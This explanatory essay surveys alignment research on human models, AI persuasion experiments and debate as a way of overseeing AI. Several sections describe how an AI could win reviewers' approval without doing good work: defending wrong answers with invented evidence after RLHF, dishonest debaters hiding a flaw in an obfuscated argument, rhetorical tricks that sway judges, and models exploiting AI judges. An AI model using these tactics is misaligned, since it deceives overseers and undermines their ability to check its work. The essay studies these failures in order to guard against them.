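An AI system can't learn what people want without assumptions about how they think and choose. Some researchers would prefer to build systems that never learn what people want. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant, one of the MIRI researchers behind logical induction, urged the field to put more effort into AI that is useful without human models. A human model is any part of an AI system, or any assumption in its design, that represents how people think, choose or approve, such as a neural network that predicts whether a person will approve of a described outcome.

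### An audit the system can anticipate

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine that engineers want a very capable AI to design the mass transit system for a new city. The engineers aren't sure the AI is safe, so they isolate it and give it data about made-up cities, some of them quite strange. Its designs look sensible and come with measurements and arguments in their favour. The engineers must decide whether to trust the AI with the real city.

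Kumar and Garrabrant think that how much to trust a design that looks good should depend on what the AI knows. If it knows a lot about transit and little about people, the design probably looks good because it is good. If it also knows what people approve of, it may have fitted the design partly to their approval. Designing well and winning approval usually lead to the same design, but where they don't, the reviewers are badly placed to notice, because the AI was aiming at their judgement. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers, which makes the score a weaker measure of how well the student knows the subject.

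Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose one design in ten is good, and reviewers pass 90 per cent of the good ones. Out of 1,000 designs:

| | Good designs that pass | Bad designs that pass | Chance that a passing design is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers pass 10% of bad designs | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% |
| The AI knows the reviewers, who pass 60% of bad designs | 90 of 100 | 540 of 900 | 14% |

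In the second case the review is hardly worth holding, since 10 per cent of the designs were good before anybody looked at them.

A human model might also improve the designs, because a planner ought to know how passengers behave. But if reviewers pass 60 per cent of bad designs, the AI would have to get four designs in ten right, instead of one, for a design that passes to still have a 50 per cent chance of being good. The argument therefore depends on whether knowledge of people improves the designs more than it improves their appearance, which could vary by task.

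Building an AI without a human model doesn't completely remove the problem. If engineers keep rejecting flawed designs and adjusting the AI, they may eventually produce one whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this less worrying because engineers make these adjustments much less often than an AI with a human model searches for something people will approve of.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses human ratings to train a model further. Reviewers had three minutes to check a model's answer to a question about a long passage. They accepted 41.0 per cent of the model's wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1 per cent afterwards, although the model had become hardly any better at the task. It had learned to defend wrong answers with selective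 or invented evidence.

These figures are now in doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* attributes much of the result to major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. It found no evidence for the original claim after correcting one of the experiments. It doesn't dispute that training a model to win approval gives the model an incentive to mislead, but the size of the effect remains unknown.

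### Bugs, threats and the cost of ignorance

Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about ordinary programming errors. A misplaced minus sign that reverses the goal of a puzzle-solving AI makes it bad at puzzles. The same error in an AI that represents human values could make it pursue whatever people most hate. A good model of human psychology would also help a faulty AI manipulate its supervisors and predict their mistakes. If an AI cares about people's values, somebody can threaten those values to get what they want from it. Finally, a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

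Kumar and Garrabrant did not regard their arguments as decisive, and they conceded that doing without human models would be hard. An AI that proved theorems or manufactured materials with atomic precision would be very powerful, but it isn't obvious how anyone would use it to bring about a good future. Even the transit problem contains information about people, since it concerns how they travel. Researchers had turned to human models because engineers who specify a task explicitly usually leave out something people care about. An AI without human models might also perform worse than its competitors.

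One reply argued that avoiding human models would make an AI less useful. Each bit of information about what people want halves the range of behaviours an AI might adopt, so the most useful AI will have many such bits and therefore understand people well. Research on AI without human models would then matter mainly if developers could refrain from building the most useful systems, which would require either strong global coordination or a single developer far ahead of the rest.

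### Garrabrant and Shah on oversight

Garrabrant's main reason for caution had changed by February 2021, when he discussed the question with Rohin Shah, another DeepMind researcher. He thought that with perhaps 20 years of work, people might learn to look inside an AI and tell whether it was thinking about physics or about humans. But he saw no hope of telling whether an AI was modeling its supervisors to help them or to manipulate them. People could at least check whether an AI was following a ban on all thinking about humans.

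Shah's main objection was that such a ban also rules out a valuable kind of supervision, in which people judge an AI's reasoning as well as its answers. An AI that receives feedback on its reasoning will learn something about the people who give it. If they withhold that feedback to keep the AI ignorant of them, it may reach correct answers by a process nobody would have approved.

Shah first claimed that how much an AI learns about people depends mostly on its task, not on the source of the feedback. During the conversation he accepted that feedback on reasoning also makes a difference. He guessed that it might give an AI that does physics ten times as much information about people, but would add almost nothing for one that does marketing. He still favoured steering AI towards work like physics and engineering.

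Shah and Garrabrant agreed that each approach has its own danger, but disagreed about where to put effort. Shah thought the approach with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. He expected a science-only AI to be safer if it were somewhat more capable than people, but more frightening if vastly more capable. It might seek more resources, quickly learn about the humans who controlled them, and turn on people who had never supervised its reasoning. Garrabrant had no plan he considered likely to succeed, so he wanted researchers to keep investigating both approaches. Much of the disagreement came from how well each expected people to understand an AI's internal workings, a question that neither theorems nor psychology had settled.

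### What language models already know

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training AI in virtual worlds instead of on human text and video. Developers of language models did the opposite. Pre-training teaches a model a great deal about people before anyone asks it to perform a task, so language models can't be kept ignorant of people. This is still possible mainly for narrow systems, such as programs that learn a board game by playing against themselves or theorem provers trained only on formal problems.

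Proof checkers offer another way to get an independent audit. When Lean checks an AI's proof, the AI gains nothing from knowing exactly what mathematicians find persuasive, so the audit's independence doesn't depend on keeping the AI ignorant of people. If a checker passed only one bad design in a thousand, a pass in the transit example would mean a 99 per cent chance that the design was good, whatever the AI knew about people. ARIA's current programme relies on this kind of check. Proof checkers can't audit a whole transit system this way, because nobody has a formal specification of a good one.

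### How well AI persuades

Whether an AI could persuade its reviewers was largely speculation in 2019. Researchers have since run many experiments on persuasion. They usually pay people to rate their agreement with a political statement, discuss it with a language model for about ten minutes, and then rate their agreement again. They compare the change in ratings with the change among people who had no persuasive conversation.

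The largest of these experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Little of the models' success came from psychological insight. Giving them information about the person added only 0.43 percentage points to their persuasive effect. Models were less persuasive when told to use "moral reframing", which appeals to the listener's own values, than when simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to supply facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, but made some leading models less accurate. With this instruction, 62 per cent of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent otherwise.

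The same researchers also built a model very close to the human model that Kumar and Garrabrant feared. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, then used it to choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two open models and reduced their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. It added only about 0.6 points to the persuasive effect of the leading commercial models. These effects are in the direction expected from the audit argument, but they are small.

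In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI competed with people with strong incentives to win, including cash prizes of up to £1,000. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
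| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters, after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. This suggests that its advantage came mainly from the volume of information it gave, so an AI that knows little about psychology might have much of the same advantage.

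Persuading people to act seems to work differently from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 people, it raised the proportion who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures, and supplying facts about the issue got the fewest of eight strategies. A theory that explains why reviewers come to like a design may therefore not predict whether they will approve it.

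Dangerous persuasion is also hard to recognise by its style. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In conversations about public policy, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained tactics such as appeals to guilt or fear when the researchers told it to use them. When they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone, 8.8 per cent did. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs about policy. A reviewer who looked only for manipulative language could miss much of the influence. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so a safety test in one population may not hold in another.

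### Why an auditor is more exposed than a voter

These effects may be much weaker in ordinary life. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people to have persuasive conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that AI's success at persuading people in studies has not carried over to the real world.

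This is less reassuring for someone who audits an AI. Voters can ignore a chatbot's arguments, but the transit reviewers have to read the AI's case for its design, much as the survey participants were paid to engage with the chatbot. Persuasion fades, but that doesn't help the reviewers much either. In the experiment with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they contacted people again five to ten months later, but a city might have started digging by then. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate. However, judging an engineering design is different from forming an opinion about public policy, and expert reviewers with time to check the claims might do considerably better.

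The results suggest some precautions that don't require an AI to be ignorant of people. Reviewers could limit how much an AI may write in its own defence, since limits on length and speed removed AI's advantage over skilled humans. Developers could also require it to be accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models allowed to lie could strengthen belief in the theory as well as weaken it, but an instruction to use only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting it. Reviewers can enforce a word limit without the AI's cooperation, but an instruction to be truthful works only if the AI follows it, and the audit is partly meant to check whether it does.

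## Experiments with people as judges

The reviewers of the transit design had only the designer's own arguments to rely on. Debate would give them a second AI, which wins by exposing the first one's mistakes. It is a method of scalable oversight, which aims to help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. Mathematicians and experimenters have alternated in improving debate since 2018, so it is the best case for comparing what each can contribute.

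### What a limited judge can decide

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train the systems on many such games, and afterwards could usually ask for an answer without a debate.

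Suppose two systems debate where someone should go on holiday, and one proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Alaska's advocate objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bali's advocate replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A full case would also cover prices, flights and the weather, but the judge follows a single line of argument. If both debaters made their best arguments, that line is evidence about how the other lines would have ended. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching them play, without understanding the moves.

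The proposal depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues regarded this as an empirical question about people. To get some idea of what debate could achieve, they replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that never makes a mistake but must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q.

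| What the judge does | Formula | Questions the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | H(q) | P: problems that are quick to solve |
| Checks an AI's answer x | For some x, H(q, x) | NP: problems whose solutions are quick to check |
| Hears an answer x and a rebuttal y | For some x and every y, H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, which includes all of NP |
| Hears a debate of polynomial length | "For some" and "for every" keep alternating | PSPACE: problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |

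Counting prime numbers shows how the last row works. Say the judge can add and can test whether one number is prime, but has no time to test the billion or so numbers below 2³⁰. A debater, Alice, states how many of them are prime, with a subtotal for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 30 rounds only one number is left, and the judge tests it. Alice can't win with a false total if Bob always knows which half to choose.

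Irving and colleagues proved that the best play in such a debate gives the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. They described this result only as an analogy, since the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and people are not error-free algorithms. They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent, but the experiment didn't test how a person would respond to an argument.

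### People in the machines' places

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Amanda Askell described debate as amplifying a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A judge who drops a bias when someone points it out would reach better conclusions with debate than alone. But a judge who welcomes any evidence for what they already believe would reward debaters for supplying it, and training would make the debaters supply more. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for those below it. They called for experiments because nobody can deduce which side of the threshold people are on.

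AI systems couldn't yet hold a serious debate in 2019, so Irving and Askell suggested that people play the debaters, with one assigned to tell the truth and the other to lie. The experimenters need a question whose answer they know but the judge doesn't, and a plausible wrong answer. The judge must be able to check a few facts, but a complete proof mustn't fit within the debate, or the debate would add nothing. The experimenters also have to remove signs of lying that an AI wouldn't show, such as a hesitant voice.

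Their own informal trials showed how easily such an experiment can mislead. In one game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about it before a judge who could see only a pixel or two. The honest debater usually won. But a judge could also expose a human liar by demanding as many details as possible in 15 seconds, a tactic that might fail against an AI that can invent details fluently. In a debate about theoretical computer science, a layperson who was present throughout believed the liar because they had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. In the next debate the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest debater.

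Safety depends on how well people judge when the liar is as good as possible, and most experts have little practice at lying. In 2019, a team at OpenAI tried to deal with this by looking for ways to make its own debates fail. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup* that they wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes' reading. They considered this a better goal than a statistically significant improvement, because debate is supposed to give honesty a systematic advantage.

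Many of the questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. Free-form debates on such questions didn't work reliably, even when bright, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debaters pretended not to understand awkward questions, steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case, and changed what they meant by a word when it suited them.

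Barnes and colleagues responded by changing the rules. Each round now focused on one disputed claim from the round before. To stop debaters being evasive, they also introduced cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know how the argument has developed since, so a liar who has kept a word vague is likely to give inconsistent answers. With human debaters, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate can stand in for the copy. Cross-examination seemed to help in practice, and the team also proved that it extends the problems debate can settle in theory from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes even harder problems.

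### A flaw that nobody can find

The new rules did not stop a dishonest debater from making an argument so large that neither side could find the mistake in it. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, so it must have smaller factors, but nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has any can choose a number X and make two claims:

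- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor of X or above.

Both debaters know that at least one claim is false. But the honest debater can't identify which one without learning something about the factors, and the dishonest debater can keep dividing the ranges into smaller ones.

A liar can do much the same with almost any subject. To defend a false conclusion F, the liar picks a related claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, the second statement is false, and if A is false, the first one is. The liar can then split both statements in the same way, using new uncertain claims, to get four statements, exactly one of which is false. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 statements, still with only one false. An honest debater who has to guess which one it is will be right in about one debate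 in a thousand. In the others, the judge will check the statement the debater picked and find it true.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that the RSA-2048 example would fool anyone, because an honest debater could explain why factors are so hard to find. They worried more about the physics questions because, as far as they could tell, a liar could construct such an argument for every one they had studied, and a judge couldn't distinguish it from an honest argument.

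Judges can't solve the problem by rejecting long arguments, because honest ones are often long too. The team wrote out two honest arguments, and less than half of each already contained about 30 claims. If a judge is 99 per cent sure of each of 60 independent claims, and the conclusion needs all of them, the judge can be only about 55 per cent sure of the conclusion. An expert may be far more confident than that for reasons that don't fit into an argument. One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. The reply was that the honest debater's only reason might be a feeling, from having worked on many physics problems, that this approach is messy.

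The evidence came from a small group of skilled debaters, who had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. It is good evidence that the strategy exists, but it doesn't show how often a trained AI would use it. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play might require too much computation. The trials showed that a person could create this situation deliberately, in ordinary language and on many subjects. Theorists could have stated the problem without experiments, but they would have had less reason to think it was common.

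### A repair that needs the whole argument

The 2018 theorem avoids obfuscation by assuming the honest debater can compute anything, including the factors of RSA-2048. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this assumption. In its simplest protocol with cross-examination, Alice writes out her complete argument, Bob names one step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Because every step is written out, Bob can find any flaw by checking the steps one at a time, which takes little longer than producing the argument did.

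The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. For example, an AI could draft a contract of any length, and people would still have to assess only a few of its sentences. But the theorem applies only if somebody can write an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. An expert whose confidence comes from experience can't write one, so the theorem doesn't cover many of the cases that troubled Barnes and Christiano.

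Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allowed for judges who don't always give the same answer. Imagine Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of its methods. She has to predict what proportion of people would agree that the study is flawed, and she says three quarters. If Bob objects, researchers ask a sample of people. Alice wins if the proportion who agree is close enough to three quarters.

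The guarantee for this version depends on a number K, which measures how sensitive the whole argument is to the people consulted. If the probability of a "yes" shifts by at most one percentage point on every question, the probability of reaching the conclusion must shift by less than K points. When this condition holds, an honest debater wins at least 60 per cent of the time, and repeating the debate can raise this arbitrarily close to 100 per cent. The number of judgements grows with K², so the method is most useful when K stays small however long the argument gets. Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol lead to millions of judgements on the disputed step, although a design that needs fewer may be possible.

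Irving and his co-authors had a computer check this theorem in Lean, so there is little reason to doubt the mathematics. The assumption about people is much less secure. The protocol treats the proportion of people who agree as the correct answer, so disagreement does no harm, but nothing protects against a mistake that most people share. If nearly everyone overlooks a flaw in the caffeine study, Alice wins by predicting that they will. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed the problem of judges who are wrong about some questions as open.

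### A repair that uses probabilities

Two years later, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, found a way to deal with obfuscation without writing everything out. Alice, the prover, still breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, now only says how probable each claim is, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a claim and states whether his probability is too high or too low. She gains an amount equal to his error if she is right and loses the same amount if she is wrong.

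Suppose Alice's argument has ten claims and exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can say that one of the ten is false but he doesn't know which, which gives each claim a 90 per cent probability of being true. If Alice picks a claim and says 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that it is true and loses 0.9 the one time it is false. An obfuscated argument therefore gains her nothing on average. She would still benefit from knowing that a claim was true, because she would then gain 0.1 every time.

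But Bob could give the same answer when all ten claims are true. He would then be calling a true conclusion certainly false, and Alice could win only 0.1 by challenging any one of his probabilities. The protocol reduces this problem by making the rewards larger in each round. It also requires the argument to be stable, which means that a little doubt about each claim can create only limited doubt about the conclusion. If each claim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε probability of changing, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

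| Argument | How it can fail | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Ten claims, all of which the conclusion needs | Each is wrong 1% of the time, never two at once, so the conclusion fails 10% of the time | 10 |
| Eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, so most studies support it | Two of the eight are always flawed, so each is flawed 25% of the time and the majority is always lost | 4 |

The main theorem has two parts. An honest Alice who knows the answer to every claim in a stable argument can expect at least a certain reward, whatever Bob does. If Alice is dishonest, a Bob with comparable computing power can always keep her average reward below a limit that falls the more often she is wrong. The second part doesn't require stability. The protocol rejects true arguments that are unstable, so people lose a correct answer in those cases but don't accept a false one.

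If training leads Alice to her best strategy against an opponent who responds well to it, she will give the correct answer with probability greater than 1 − 5ε. The conditions for this are strict. For an argument with three levels of claims and a ρ of 4, to be right more than 95 per cent of the time, Alice must know all the relevant answers in all but about one question in 25,600, and her arguments must be stable equally often. The bound on the estimator's computation also rises steeply with the number of claims at each level. It includes a factor of 512 for three claims and more than a billion for ten.

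The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him using the true answers, which developers won't have. They would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. An earlier version of the paper also defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. The last three of the paper's six authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the new definition. Mathematicians can find this kind of mistake by themselves, without an experiment.

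Other theorists have continued this work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies the same notion of stability, which mathematicians already knew as fractional block sensitivity. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses one AI instead of two for some computations that involve human judgement. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), if debate can settle a problem at all, the number of bits the judge needs to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds a fixed number of bits. This result applies to a judge who reads every bit correctly, and it doesn't predict how often people will misunderstand what they read.

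### How well people judge debates

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier results as mixed. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't make judges more accurate on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension. A year later Michael and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate did better than consultancy. Khan and colleagues used the same arrangement in 2024 and found that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges, especially when the debaters were more persuasive.

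Hiding a text from the judge is a convenient substitute for expertise, but it gives the debaters a very simple advantage. When Kenton and colleagues removed that advantage in 2024, debate no longer consistently did better than letting the judge answer directly. In 2026 Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is expected, since debaters who know no more than the judge have little to contribute.

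Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words, with no hidden text. Across five experiments, 507 people chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards. About half began with a false belief about the general topic.

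| What people judged | Correct before | Correct after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statements in the debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Different statements on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| The statements, after consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| The statements in the debate, by weighted vote of a group | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

Here p is the probability of a change at least this large if the method had no effect. The evidence that debate improves judgement is therefore fair, but there is no good evidence that the improvement carries over to related questions. People who were highly confident after a debate were more often right, and those who had been less confident beforehand gained more from it. Still, random guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, and Barnes and colleagues had aimed for more than 90 per cent. An AI trained on these verdicts would be rewarded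 for the wrong answer in about two debates out of five.

Replacing people with AI judges didn't reliably help. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, possibly by chance. The debaters in these experiments also hadn't been trained to win debates. Carro and colleagues note that such models are trained to be truthful, so a debater trained to win might lie better. In other research, models trained by debate learned to exploit the AI that judged them, although one 2026 experiment found that debate training led to less cheating than ordinary AI feedback did.

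In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric can win a debate. They generated 68 debates about four detective stories, in which one AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of them, one side used a technique meant to exploit a known bias: returning to an early piece of information, committing a logical fallacy, using needless jargon or being verbose. The same technique sometimes helped the right side and sometimes the wrong one. Each of 369 people judged one debate and received an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit.

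The techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. In a case that would otherwise divide judges evenly, the manipulative side would win 58.6 per cent of the time. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but the experiment had too few judges to establish an effect for any one of them.

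The longer speeches contained an additional supporting reason, and a judge who gave it some weight wasn't necessarily being irrational. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had changed the verdict of at least one of six language models, so a typical rhetorical trick may have a smaller effect. But a debater trained over millions of games would also keep whatever worked, and would have many more techniques to choose from than these four.

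### When more judges help

Weighted votes did best in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. Mathematics can explain why groups help and when they don't. Condorcet's jury theorem applies to independent judges who are each more likely to be right than wrong. If each is right 57.6 per cent of the time, a majority vote of 101 judges will be right about 94 per cent of the time, and a larger jury will do better.

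The theorem also works in the other direction. If a question is misleading enough that each judge has only a 42.4 per cent chance of being right, the majority of 101 judges will be wrong about 94 per cent of the time. An average accuracy of 57.6 per cent could come from judges who do equally well on every question, or from judges who do very well on most questions and badly on the rest. A large jury would nearly always be right in the first case, but in the second it would reliably be wrong on the questions that judges do badly on, and an AI in training could discover which questions those are.

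Discussion makes judges less independent. Carro and colleagues found that when panels of similar judges deliberated, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority adopted it. This happened even when the correct judges had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, which suggests that juries should be made up of people who make different mistakes, and psychologists would have to identify those people.

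### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

Bias is only one difficulty with human judges. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that alignment depends on human judgement at every stage, from choosing training data to overseeing finished systems. They identify five bottlenecks, which the table lists alongside the experiments on debate.

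| Bottleneck | How it affects a judge | Evidence from the debate experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Biased and context-sensitive judgement | The way someone presents a case changes the verdict | Rhetoric moved verdicts by 8.6 points |
| Plural and contested values | Judges disagree about what a good answer is | Very little, since most questions had a known answer |
| Limited attention and throughput | Judges skim, get tired or can't keep up | Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of 400 people for reading too fast or failing a check on the story |
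| Limited counterfactual reasoning | Judges must imagine what a different action would have led to | Very little, since most questions were about facts |
| Expertise-limited verification | Judges can't check a specialist's claims | Able judges still failed on physics questions after about an hour |

The theorems about debate mainly address judges' limited knowledge and time, by reducing a large question to a few small ones. They can't remove a bias in how people answer the small questions, and if people disagree about values, somebody still has to decide whose answers count. *The cognitive science of AI alignment*, by some of the same researchers, adds that values change over time and that talking to AI systems may change them. A proof that treats human judgement as fixed would then no longer describe the judgements people make.

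Attention can be a problem even when the questions are easy. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* gives the example of an auditor who looks for sabotage in an AI's work. Nearly everything the auditor sees is harmless, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare exception. Many of the online workers Barnes and Christiano hired gave poor verdicts, apparently because they weren't paying attention or reasoned badly. The researchers began to accept only people who answered all five questions on a test of attention and critical reasoning and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debates would still be hard for them.

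One response is to share the work between people and AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues propose that the two together should judge better than either could alone. As an invented example, suppose an AI rater is confident about 80 of 100 answers and judges 95 per cent of those correctly, but only 55 per cent of the other 20. People judge 75 per cent of each group correctly. If people judged the 20 and the AI judged the rest, they would get 91 right, compared with 87 for the AI alone and 75 for people alone.

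| Who judges | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| People alone | 75 |
| The AI alone | 87 |
| The AI when confident, people otherwise | 91 |

The gain depends on people being better than the AI at the cases it finds hard, which they may not be. If people see the AI's verdict first and simply agree with it, the total falls back to 87. UK AISI asks researchers to find out when people rely too much on an AI assistant and when they ignore good advice. The averages also don't show which answers the AI rater gets wrong. If it were confidently wrong about the most dangerous ones, it would never send them to a person, so somebody would have to check a sample of its confident verdicts as well.

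### Testing the repaired protocol

Experiments with people showed that obfuscation was a practical problem, and mathematicians then proved that a different set of rules, called prover-estimator debate, would overcome it under certain conditions. Experiments are again needed to find out whether real debates meet those conditions. UK AISI describes the protocol as untested and wants researchers to try it with human participants. The institute also says that proving a protocol stable in practice may be impossible, and suggests making small changes to what people see and measuring how much the results change.

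Such an experiment could show judges two versions of the same argument that differ only in how strongly one study supports the conclusion. If a slight change often reverses their verdict, ρ is large and the theorem guarantees little. ρ might differ between medicine and engineering, and judges might reverse their verdicts more often when they are tired or when the debaters use the techniques that Liu and colleagues tested.

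Stability may also be hard to assess for the questions that matter most. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers AI systems that do alignment research, where people must combine many uncertain results into a judgement about whether a new system is safe. It objects that existing protocols, including debate, have no good way to combine correlated evidence. Twelve experiments that all rely on the same faulty measurement provide little more evidence than one. A debater could truthfully cite all twelve, and a judge who didn't know about the shared flaw would become far too confident.

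## How people come to care about others, as evidence for AI design

Debate relies on human judges partly because most people care whether a wrong verdict would hurt someone. Some researchers hope to learn how people come to care about others and build something similar into AI, so that less depends on the judge. This bolder use of psychology treats the human mind as evidence about what motives a machine could have.

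### Turner and Pope's case for studying people

In 2022 the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that their field was neglecting its best evidence, human beings, who are the only known general intelligences and who acquire values by learning. Turner wrote up the argument and credited it to Pope's habit of asking how people handle an alignment problem before inventing a solution.

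Turner began by arguing that researchers should have some evidence that an idea is relevant to alignment before pursuing it, since even a clever idea can be irrelevant. His main example was the diamond problem, which MIRI had posed as part of its research on ideal agents. The standard article on the problem moved quickly from an AI that values diamonds to AIXI-tl, an idealised agent that searches through computer programs, and then to the task of finding the concept of a diamond inside one of those programs. Turner saw no evidence for that move, though he later added that there might be good reasons to study the task that the article hadn't given.

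But people who value diamonds do exist, and some physical process made them that way. That process has an explanation even if nobody has found it, whereas there may be no way to make AIXI-tl value diamonds. Turner also expected the first AGI to acquire its values much as a person does during life. He compared people to protein computers trained by aliens, some of which had come to share human values. If aliens had done this, he argued, many alignment researchers should make it their top priority to find out how.

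One reader knew of nobody who valued diamonds for their chemical structure, and thought marketing had made them a status symbol. This is a fair criticism of the example, since an engineer who wants an AI to value diamonds as carbon crystals won't learn much from people who value them as status symbols. Concern for other people is a better example. Another reader compared the argument to announcing that atomic nuclei contain a lot of energy, which is true but doesn't explain how to extract it.

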